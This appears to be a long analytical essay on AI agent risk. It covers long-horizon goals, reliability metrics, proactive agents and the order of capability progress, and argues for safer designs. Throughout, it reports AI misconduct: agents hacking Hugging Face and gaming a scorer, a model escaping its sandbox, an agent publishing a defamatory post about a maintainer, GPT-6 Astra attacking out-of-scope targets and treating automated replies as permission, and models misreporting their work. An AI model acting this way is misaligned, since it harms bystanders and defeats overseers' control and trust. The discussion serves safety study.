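To test directly whether long tasks produce long-range goals, researchers could train copies of one model on tasks lasting an hour, a day and a week, with the same total amount of training. They would then offer each copy a choice between a higher score now and a resource that it could use only after the task had ended. Shah's default prediction is that every copy takes the score. If long tasks do produce long-range goals, the copies trained on longer tasks should give up more of the score for the resource. The copies would have to be unaware that the choice was a test. They would also need similar abilities, because a more capable model might just be better at recognising what the resource is good for.

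Apollo hopes to find scaling laws for scheming, formulas that predict which kinds of scheming get worse as models grow. Its first experiments will study whether models learn to game their oversight. These experiments assume nothing about the models' ultimate motives, so they will not directly show how far into the future a model's goals extend.

Records from real training runs would also help. In *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, Apollo argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, because a scheming model conceals its aims. Assessors could inspect intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks and the rewards it received. Shah's view would gain support if the model sought resources only where doing so raised its score and stopped when the task ended. Apollo's concern would look stronger if resource-seeking persisted in tasks where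 it earned no reward, especially after the developer moved to longer tasks.

METR has called for investigations of this kind into serious incidents, to establish what motives drove the misconduct and how training produced them. Its own work on Hugging Face could not establish this because the earlier incidents during training were out of scope. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, readers also objected that the investigators never had access to the main model and so could not test how it behaved under different conditions. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and had cut off its own researchers' access too.

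## Reliability on long tasks: fewer accidents or more effective misconduct

Whatever its goal, an agent can complete a long task only if no mistake stops it along the way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept working for days, and less reliable ones would probably have stalled early. But an unreliable agent can also cause harm by mistake, for example by paying the wrong supplier. Making agents more reliable should therefore prevent accidents but also help harmful plans succeed. Which effect is larger depends partly on how agents fail now and partly on what developers make more reliable.

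### Success half the time and success four times in five

METR times skilled people on each of its tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Claude Mythos has horizons of about 17 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%, so an owner who wants it to succeed four times in five instead of half the time has to give it tasks about a sixth as long.

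The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Mythos give a β of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives about three minutes, close to the four minutes in *Current Limitations of LLMs*, so that figure is probably an extrapolation too. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

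METR finds similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. If the horizons keep doubling every four months, the 80% horizon will reach 17 hours in about ten months, while the 99% horizon will need eight doublings, or two years and eight months, to get there. But doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. The estimated 99% horizon falls in this range, so a small improvement could lengthen it a lot.

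The long end of the scale is uncertain for a different reason. When METR (2026) introduced the suite behind these figures, it acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models remained weaker at work that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

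Records from real work support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. So the wholesaler should probably not count on an agent to complete three-hour bookkeeping tasks 80% of the time.

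### How agents fail on longer tasks

Suppose the bookkeeping agent fails to close the books. It may have pursued a wrong goal, such as making the figures look good, or it may just have lost its way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to separate these cases by giving a model the same task many times. They expect a model with a wrong goal to fail the same way each time, and a confused one to fail differently. They split the error into two parts:

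error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent deviation from the right answer, and variance is the scatter between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every attempt makes the same mistake and 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, questions about the model's attitude to topics such as its own survival, and 500 software repairs, with at least 30 attempts at each item. In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks also take longer, so the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

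Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were, if anything, less consistent. In a toy experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. Larger networks improved faster at aiming for the right target than at keeping steadily to the path.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like agents pursuing a goal nobody trained them to have. If so, greater reliability would mostly prevent harm. They make an exception for bad goals that developers train in by mistake, as in reward hacking. The later Hugging Face incident looks like that exception, because hundreds of agents worked persistently to understand a scorer.

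The measure is less informative about rare misconduct. Take one software test that the model passes in a share p of its attempts. The formula gives

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p)

so error-incoherence is simply p, the chance that a failed test would pass on another attempt. A model that fails the test by accident in three attempts out of 30 scores 0.9. A model that deliberately sabotages it in three attempts out of 30, following the same careful plan each time, also scores 0.9. Harmful plans are presumably rare, and this measure would count most of their effects as incoherence.

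In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, RobertM (2026) makes the related criticism that a very capable system could have almost no bias and slightly more variance than bias, and so count as highly incoherent despite being thoroughly effective. RobertM also objects that the study basically assumes models aren't deceptive and draws conclusions about superintelligence from weak evidence on model size, but accepts that it could have honestly reported the result on task length.

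One of the researchers replied under the post that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency across attempts, that they had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt fit together, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call the result on long tasks their most robust finding. They also maintain that a deceptive model would fail consistently, so its errors would show up as bias. That seems right for a model that misbehaves in most attempts, but not for one that waits for a rare opportunity.

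Even in the result on task length, some of the scatter could come from the questions instead of the models, because a short argument may plausibly support only one or two answers while a long one can lead to almost any answer. The study is decent evidence that long attempts go wrong in varied ways, but it provides little evidence about how often an agent carries out a coherent harmful plan.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

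An average success rate does not show the predictability that Prunty and colleagues value, because an agent that always fails the same four tasks in ten scores the same as one that fails any task 40% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy, with 12 metrics in four groups:

- consistency between repeated runs
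- robustness to reworded requests, changed data formats and faulty tools
- predictability, meaning whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often it breaks set constraints and how much harm follows

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that need web searches and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with five rewordings of the request. In another set of runs, the team made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

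The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Many handled a failed tool better than a reworded request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to solve a problem.

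Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable agent is guaranteed to be reliable only at perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. They note that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, for example in brainstorming, and suggest that users weight the metrics to suit the job.

The consistency score can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become more useful. Slow progress on this score can therefore accompany large gains in usefulness. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and uses a language model to judge safety.

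METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. This seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' findings, perhaps because they try to remove the effect of accuracy, whereas METR's kind of reliability shows up as higher accuracy.

The safety scores, which are left out of the overall average so that it doesn't hide rare disasters, improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer constraints, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. So some kinds of accident have become rarer, even though agents still behave differently from one run to the next.

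### A simple model of accidents and harmful plans

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Like the earlier calculation for the month-end close, it assumes that every task has 200 independent steps, all of which must succeed. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes 13.4% of its tasks, while one with a 99.9% rate completes 81.9%.

Suppose a share q of tasks are harmful plans, whether a user requested them or the agent chose them. A completed plan does harm M, and a failed one does none. A failed ordinary task does harm A. If s is the completion rate, the expected harm per task is

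H = q · s · M + (1 − q) · (1 − s) · A

The more reliable agent fails 68.5 percentage points fewer of its ordinary tasks, but completes 68.5 points more of its harmful plans. Reliability therefore lowers expected harm only while

qM < (1 − q)A

If one task in a thousand is a harmful plan, q is 0.001 and M must stay below 999 times A. The table shows the expected harm from 1,000 tasks, in units of A.

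| Harm from a completed plan | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × A | 879 | 263 |
| 999 × A | 999 | 999 |
| 10,000 × A | 2,205 | 8,368 |

If a botched month-end close costs the wholesaler $500 to fix, the break-even point is a plan that does $499,500 of damage. That figure depends heavily on q, which nobody knows well. At one harmful plan in a million tasks, the break-even value of M would be almost a million times A.

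Oversight also changes the limit. If a monitor stops 90% of harmful plans but no accidents, the limit rises from 999 to 9,990 times A. But greater reliability may weaken oversight. An owner who has found no errors since January has less reason to keep reading the agent's work, and may stop before the one month when the agent attempts a harmful plan.

### Changing the assumptions

Real errors are not independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra care would help mainly with the mixed third. More reliability would therefore not make an agent more dangerous if a harmful plan needs only work it already does perfectly, and would matter less than a new skill if the plan needs something it can never do.

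Agents also repair mistakes. If an agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and it completes the same 81.9% of tasks. This kind of reliability may carry a particular risk, because a command that fails by accident can look much like one that a safeguard has blocked. An agent trained to work around accidental failures may also work around safeguards, as OpenAI's long-running model did with its sandbox.

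Harmful plans may also be shorter than ordinary tasks. When reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a 20-step plan's chance of success rises only from 81.8% to 98%, so M could be about 4,200 times A before the added reliability increased total harm. A 1,000-step plan's chance of success rises from almost zero to 37%. The model's assumption that harmful plans and ordinary tasks are equally long is therefore close to the worst case for reliability.

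Many failures are harmless, which lowers the limit for M. An agent that gives up and reports the problem wastes some time but damages nothing. If only one failed task in 20 does harm A, the limit falls from 999 to about 50 times A. But failed plans can also do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. If an unfinished plan does half as much harm as a finished one, the limit doubles from 999 to 1,998 times A.

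These changes move the limit anywhere from about 50 to several thousand, so the model cannot show whether reliability has made today's agents safer overall. To find out, a developer would need its own records of attempted misconduct and ordinary accidents, and would have to weight each incident by the damage it caused.

### Following instructions and reaching goals

The model represents reliability as a single quantity, but the word has two senses here. Suppose the owner tells the agent to close the books without contacting any suppliers. *Reliable goal attainment* means that the agent nearly always closes the books. *Reliable instruction-following* means that it also avoids contacting suppliers, and stops if it cannot finish the job otherwise. In the speedrun, OpenAI's model reached its goal by breaking a limit, so it was more reliable at attaining its goal and less reliable at following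 instructions.

METR's time horizons mainly measure whether agents achieve their goals, although its reviewers look for reward hacking and re-score the affected runs. Rabanser and colleagues use a compliance metric to measure whether agents follow rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. They warn that an agent can score well on reliability and still pursue goals its user does not share.

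Developers can therefore improve an agent's ability to complete tasks and its obedience to limits separately, with different effects on harmful plans. Let k be the chance that an agent obeys a limit that rules out a given plan, and s the chance that it completes the plan if it doesn't obey. It then completes the plan with probability (1 − k)s. If s rises from 13.4% to 81.9%, breaches have to become at least 6.1 times rarer to keep the number of completed plans from rising. If k also rises from 50% to 95%, the share of harmful plans completed falls from 6.7% to 4.1%, and ordinary accidents fall as well.

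Better instruction-following also prevents accidents directly. An agent with a 1% chance each day of forgetting the rule about suppliers has an 18% chance of breaking it in a month of 20 working days. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the monthly chance is 2%. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions is one way to reduce the daily chance, and it doesn't make any safeguard easier to get past.

An agent that recognises its own likely failures can prevent accidents without becoming better at completing any task. The agent that gets 99% of steps right fails 86.6% of its ordinary tasks. If it correctly flags nine in ten of those failures and hands the tasks back before doing damage, only 8.7% of ordinary tasks end in an accident. The agent with 99.9% success per step has accidents in 18.1%, and it completes six times as many harmful plans. But the first agent returns 78% of its ordinary tasks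 unfinished, so few customers would pay for it. A useful product needs both some reliability and some ability to recognise likely failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

Another option is to compare several attempts before acting. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged. They point out that this is impractical for irreversible actions. The wholesaler cannot average payments it has already made, but three copies of the agent could each draft the payments, and the system could send only those on which at least two agree. This would remove many random errors. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of drafting the same fraudulent payment, two or more will do so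 only about three times in a million. The benefit disappears if the copies can coordinate, as the Hugging Face agents did, or if something in the task prompts all three to cheat.

If a fraudster is giving the instructions, an agent that follows them well makes the fraud more likely to succeed, unless the developer's limits take priority over the user's instructions. An agent may also obey only while it expects someone to check. Even so, training agents to follow instructions is a safer way to make them reliable than training them to finish tasks even if they have to break limits. Developers' tests should therefore count a task as failed if the agent broke a limit to complete it, and should score an agent that stops and says the task is unfinished above one that causes an accident.

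## Agents that act without being asked

An agent's instructions don't cover every situation. For example, a wholesaler's bookkeeping agent may have no instructions on whether to challenge a supplier that raises its prices by 12%. A proactive agent has to decide whether responding to the increase is part of its job, and the owner may not learn of that decision until the supplier replies.

### What starts a proactive agent

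A language model does nothing until it receives text. An agent that seems to act spontaneously therefore depends on an ordinary program that sends text to the model when no person has typed anything. With a scheduled wake-up, the program runs the model at set times, such as every half hour, with a prompt to check whether anything needs attention. With an event trigger, the program runs the model when something happens, such as when an email arrives or someone comments on code.

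The program also gives the model standing instructions about the agent's purpose and behavior. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own machine, keeps these in text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a group that runs several such agents, describes a file called SOUL.md with the agent's personality, values and communication style. The agent reads this file at the start of every session, along with any notes it has kept.

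The model then looks at the new information and chooses whether to stay silent, ask a question, report something or act. Usually it should stay silent, because nothing has happened that the owner needs to know about. On a half-hour timer, the bookkeeping agent makes this choice 48 times a day. Each time, it could start something unwanted, no matter how rarely the owner asks it for anything.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

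In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its work. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that coding agents had brought many open-source projects a surge of poor contributions. Matplotlib had responded by requiring that any new code involve a person who could show they understood the changes.

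The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. According to the programmer Willison (2026), it offered a small speed improvement for a task the project had labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the request, which he describes as routine. The agent then researched him, wrote a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and replied to the closed request with a link to the post. According to the incident summary in the AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md*, Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims and warned that the post could harm his reputation and mislead readers or other agents.

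The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. That aim conflicted with matplotlib's rule before the agent had written any code.

The operator had set the agent up on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak his personal data. He also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish anything under its own name.

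The operator says he neither requested the post nor read it before it appeared, and The Decoder reports that he has apologised. If he is telling the truth, the agent itself chose to respond to the rejection by publicly attacking a person. A merely persistent agent might have revised its code and submitted it again.

But the operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to blame the agent, while Shambaugh could see only its public actions. It is also unclear which model wrote the post. The AI Incident Database lists the SOUL.md file among the systems implicated, but a single incident cannot show how much that file contributed. Researchers would have to replay the rejection many times with different files and models to find out.

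The agent may have started the attack by itself, but the operator could have switched it off. Instead, the operator left it running for six days after the post came out. Shambaugh points out in a later post, which Longterm Wiki preserves, that the operator never explained why.

### What a human request contributes to safety

When the owner asks the bookkeeping agent to reconcile the bank account, they have chosen the moment, expect a result and will probably look at it. If the agent starts a dispute with a supplier unasked at three in the morning, nobody is waiting for the outcome, and perhaps nobody will check it.

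A request also limits what the agent should do. Reconciling a bank account does not include writing to suppliers, so a monitor that sees the agent drafting such a letter has good reason to stop it. If the agent is working from a standing instruction to look after the firm's interests, the monitor has much less reason to intervene, because the agent could defend almost any action as serving those interests. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Someone who asks for a task can expect to be held responsible for it, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator could say that he had never asked for the post.

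Ordinary requests are often vague too, so this protection was never complete. In July 2026, AISI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, with live internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how they could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the network. AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed.

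### GPT-6 Astra and targets outside its scope

AISI later studied this kind of behaviour deliberately in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. The model's instructions were only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole scenario, so the tests could not harm any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

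In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on simulated software outside the scope of the evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* had already reported that, in ordinary programming work, GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

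Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So training an agent to ask first is not enough if it will treat an automated reply as permission.

Clearer limits helped considerably. After AISI reworded the instructions to restrict the evaluation to a list of local systems, Astra attacked outside targets only occasionally. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, gives figures of 60 out of 499 runs (12%) before a change of this kind and two out of 500 (0.4%) afterwards. Because there were only two cases after the change, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. MindStudio's starting figure is also well below 29.2%, so the two figures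 probably come from different versions of the test or count different actions.

The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in normal use, where the classifiers are on and few tasks involve hacking. The model may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results, but still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

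OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within scope had the opposite result. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. It also calls Astra the company's most aligned model.

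The two results do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid a failure in one kind of situation without learning to avoid it in others. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is what happened. It cites OpenAI's simulation of programming work, in which Astra seriously misbehaved about half as often as Sol, but milder misbehaviour was almost as common. The critique argues that this pattern is hard to explain in any other way, but a developer could also produce it by deliberately concentrating on the worst misbehaviour. AISI's result is better evidence for the critique's conclusion, because Astra did worse than Sol in a situation that OpenAI had not designed.

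### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the same day that AISI published its findings, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and use it for more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said it also did not quite meet the bar in how it reported its work to users.

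In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, or relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, for example by misreporting what it had and had not done. These faults are worse together than alone. If the bookkeeping agent writes to a supplier without permission but tells the owner straight away, the owner can phone the supplier and apologise. If it leaves the letter out of its report, the owner doesn't know there is anything to correct.

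According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult, but OpenAI also had to weigh this greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Neither Rai nor Mint gives failure rates, so it is hard to judge how far the model fell short or how much usefulness OpenAI would have had to give up to fix it.

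After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 may still report more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, but OpenAI released it with a weakness in one of the two areas that had kept GPT-6.1 from release.

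### The value of unrequested reports

Some initiative makes an agent safer. Suppose the bookkeeping agent pays the wrong supplier and realises its mistake the next day. If it speaks only when asked, the owner won't hear about the error, because they have no reason to ask about a payment that looks normal. If it reports the error unprompted, the owner has a chance to recover the money before the supplier spends it.

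Asking an agent afterwards whether it did anything wrong is a poor substitute for having it volunteer its mistakes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's earlier work on cheating in cybersecurity tests, models often failed to admit cheating when questioned, and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Training an agent to volunteer its mistakes therefore also means training it to recognise them.

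An agent that reports most of its errors can create a false sense of security, because its owner comes to take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the agent reports 19 out of 20 serious errors and the owner stops checking the books, nobody will catch the twentieth. That error may also be the worst one, if the agent has learned that admitting serious errors earns it less approval.

It also matters whom the agent tells. If it suspects that an invoice is fraudulent and tells the owner, the owner can look into it, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If it tells the police or the supplier's other customers, the owner cannot take the accusation back. MJ Rathbun's post was a kind of complaint about unfair treatment. If the agent had sent it to the operator as a draft, he could have deleted it, provided he was reading his messages.

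The difficult case is when the owner is committing the fraud, because reporting it to the owner achieves nothing and an agent that never contacts anyone else could help conceal a crime. But letting agents contact the authorities by themselves would expose innocent people to accusations based on a misread ledger. A more cautious design would have the agent refuse to process the invoice and record its reasons where an auditor could find them.

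### Notifying, proposing and acting

Designers can give an agent different amounts of freedom to follow up on what it notices. The table shows how this applies to the 12% price rise.

| Design | What the agent does | Who decides whether to complain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tells the owner that prices have risen | The owner | Too many messages |
| Propose | Drafts a letter and waits for approval | The owner | The owner may approve drafts without reading them |
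| Act | Sends the letter and reports it afterwards | The agent | Nobody can recall the letter |

How sure the agent needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the owner would want the intervention, B the benefit if so, and C the cost if not. Intervening is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

Cursor's 25% threshold for showing a code suggestion follows the same rule, with B = 0.75 and C = 0.25. For the bookkeeping agent, suppose a useful notification saves the owner nine minutes and a useless one wastes one minute. The agent should then notify whenever p is above 10%. A letter to the supplier might save 30 minutes if the owner wanted it, but might take ten hours to put right if not, so the agent should send it unasked only if p is above 95%. If the agent is 60% sure that the owner would want to complain, it should mention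 the price rise but not send the letter.

An agent needs about as little confidence to propose a draft as to send a notification, because a bad draft wastes only the time it takes to read. A proposal also gives the owner most of the benefit of a finished letter. But the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of p, so an agent that overestimates its judgement will overstep even if it applies the rule perfectly.

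Evaluators of a proactive agent need to count both its useful and its unwanted interventions. Suppose the bookkeeping agent wakes up 1,000 times in three weeks, and 20 of those occasions need attention. It correctly intervenes on 18 of them, but also intervenes on 5% of the other 980, which adds 49 unwanted interventions. Only 27% of its interventions are useful. In a test where half of the 1,000 occasions needed attention, the same agent would make 450 useful interventions and 25 unwanted ones, so 95% would be useful. A benchmark can therefore make an agent look far less intrusive than it will be at work, unless its designers include enough occasions on which the agent should do nothing.

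The 49 mistakes would waste 49 minutes of the owner's time if the agent only sent notifications, but if it sent letters to suppliers, they would waste 490 hours.

OpenAI's advice to developers using GPT-6.2 combines these designs. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should stop and ask if the scope changes substantially, if something blocks it or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. Developers can also let it ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Asking then delays the work less, so there is less reason to train agents to guess.

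These are still only instructions, and the model has to judge what counts as reversible. It might regard sending an email as routine. The wholesaler would be safer if the agent's email account could save drafts but not send them, because a misjudgement would then produce only an unwanted draft. A person should also approve each letter individually, and the software should treat silence or an automatic reply as a refusal. The owner could still let the agent act alone where mistakes are easy to undo, such as when it merges two records for the same supplier and keeps a copy of the originals.

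## How the order of progress changes the risk

A bookkeeping agent that can draft letters but not send them is fairly harmless, whatever its other abilities. Once it can send them, the risk depends on how well it works over long periods and what it has learned since January. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each gap. It lists weight-based and text-based learning separately because they differ so much in how easy they are to undo.

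| Gap that closes | New harm | Safeguard that weakens | Can anyone undo it? | Safer version | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based learning | Habits that users reward reach every customer and may spread to unrelated behaviour | Testing before release | Yes, by returning to an earlier checkpoint, which loses later learning | Bounded updates and screened training data | Moderate: Composer gamed its rewards in a live product, but only deliberate fine-tuning has produced the wider spread |
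| Text-based learning | The agent applies a bad lesson or a casual preference where it doesn't belong | Testing before release, and the habit of asking for confirmation | Usually, by deleting the note and any copies | Narrow notes, with tests that compare the agent with and without them | Moderate: several controlled experiments, nearly all in simulation |
| Long-horizon reliability | The agent finishes harmful plans and keeps trying to get past restrictions | The agent's own failures, and approval of single actions | Developers can retrain the model but cannot recall a leak | Training that rewards keeping to limits and stopping | Strong that persistence causes incidents, weak on the net effect |
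| Proactivity | The agent starts disputes or attacks that nobody decided on | The human request, which sets limits and means someone expects a result | Owners can switch it off but cannot recall a letter | Notifications and drafts | Weak: one public case with an anonymous operator, plus simulations |

Most of this evidence concerns one missing capability at a time, and nobody has directly measured the effect of order. To do that, researchers would have to add the three capabilities to copies of one model in each of the six possible orders and compare the harm at each step. For now, any ranking of the orders relies on reasoning from cases, and the numbers in the bookkeeping examples are invented.

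Every order ends with the same agent, one that learns, finishes long jobs and starts work without being asked. The order can therefore affect the risk only through the stages in between, which differ in how much harm they do and how much developers can learn from them about what is coming next.

### Long-horizon reliability before continual learning

Suppose 10,000 wholesalers use identical copies of an agent that closes the monthly books unaided and remembers nothing from one month to the next. It enters a credit note twice in one close out of 2,000. A single owner would see this error about once in 167 years, but it happens about five times a month across all customers. The developer soon hears about it, reproduces it on the same weights and sends everyone the same correction. If each copy had been learning from its own owner since January, each complaint might have a different cause.

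The drawback of identical copies is that they fail together. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, warns that a shared checkpoint can cause correlated errors across a fleet. If the tax authority changes a form, all 10,000 agents may file it wrongly on the same day.

An agent with fixed weights can also change its behaviour during a job. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused an unsafe action or urged caution, but carried out the action later in the interaction. Tests that count refusals can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. At least one model did not show this drift, and simple rules that check each action before it runs would have caught every recorded case. The developer also has to control what surrounds the model. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a change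 to a prompt template, a list of tools or a memory policy can reopen a privacy leak that an earlier fix had closed.

A larger problem may come when the developer finally adds learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people commonly assume. An overhang is unused potential that one missing piece could release all at once. If the agent can already run a firm's finances for weeks when it starts to learn, any drift begins in a system that can do a lot of damage. After a year without finding errors, the owner has probably stopped checking, and auditors have had no practice on weaker agents that learn.

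On the other hand, capable models with fixed weights could help people work out how to add learning safely, but only if those models are trustworthy. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting out of its sandbox even though it was not capable of lasting learning.

I still think this is the best of the four orders for finding and correcting faults, as long as the agent becomes reliable at keeping to limits as well as at finishing jobs. The advantage could disappear if the agent improved much faster at finishing jobs than at keeping to limits. It could also disappear if training on week-long tasks gave models goals that outlast the tasks, as Apollo fears, because every copy would then have the same bad goals.

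### Continual learning before long-horizon reliability

Now suppose the agent learns from experience but can manage only small jobs, such as preparing a payment. It prepares 40 a day, and the owner reviews them each evening. If the agent discovers on Monday that splitting a payment avoids the second signature, the owner can find out that night, after 40 payments at most. An agent that handled a whole month of payments on its own could prepare 800 before anyone looked.

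Drift would therefore begin while it was easy to correct. Auditors could practise comparing real customers' copies with a frozen reference copy and test the accuracy of their drift forecasts before much depended on them.

Practice with weak agents is useful only if its lessons carry over to stronger ones. A weak agent probably drifts mainly towards whatever earns approval, as the refund agent did in the misevolution experiments. A stronger agent might also change its goals by reflecting on conflicts between them, though no experiment has yet shown this. Quick feedback also misses harms that people enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

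Bad lessons can also outlast the weak agent that learned them. Suppose the developer installs a more reliable model and gives it the old agent's notes, including one saying that signatures can wait when someone is away. That note did little damage while the old agent prepared single payments, but the new model applies it to the whole month's payment run and makes no other mistakes that would lead someone to notice the problem. The developer could discard the notes at every upgrade, but the customer would lose much of what they have been paying for.

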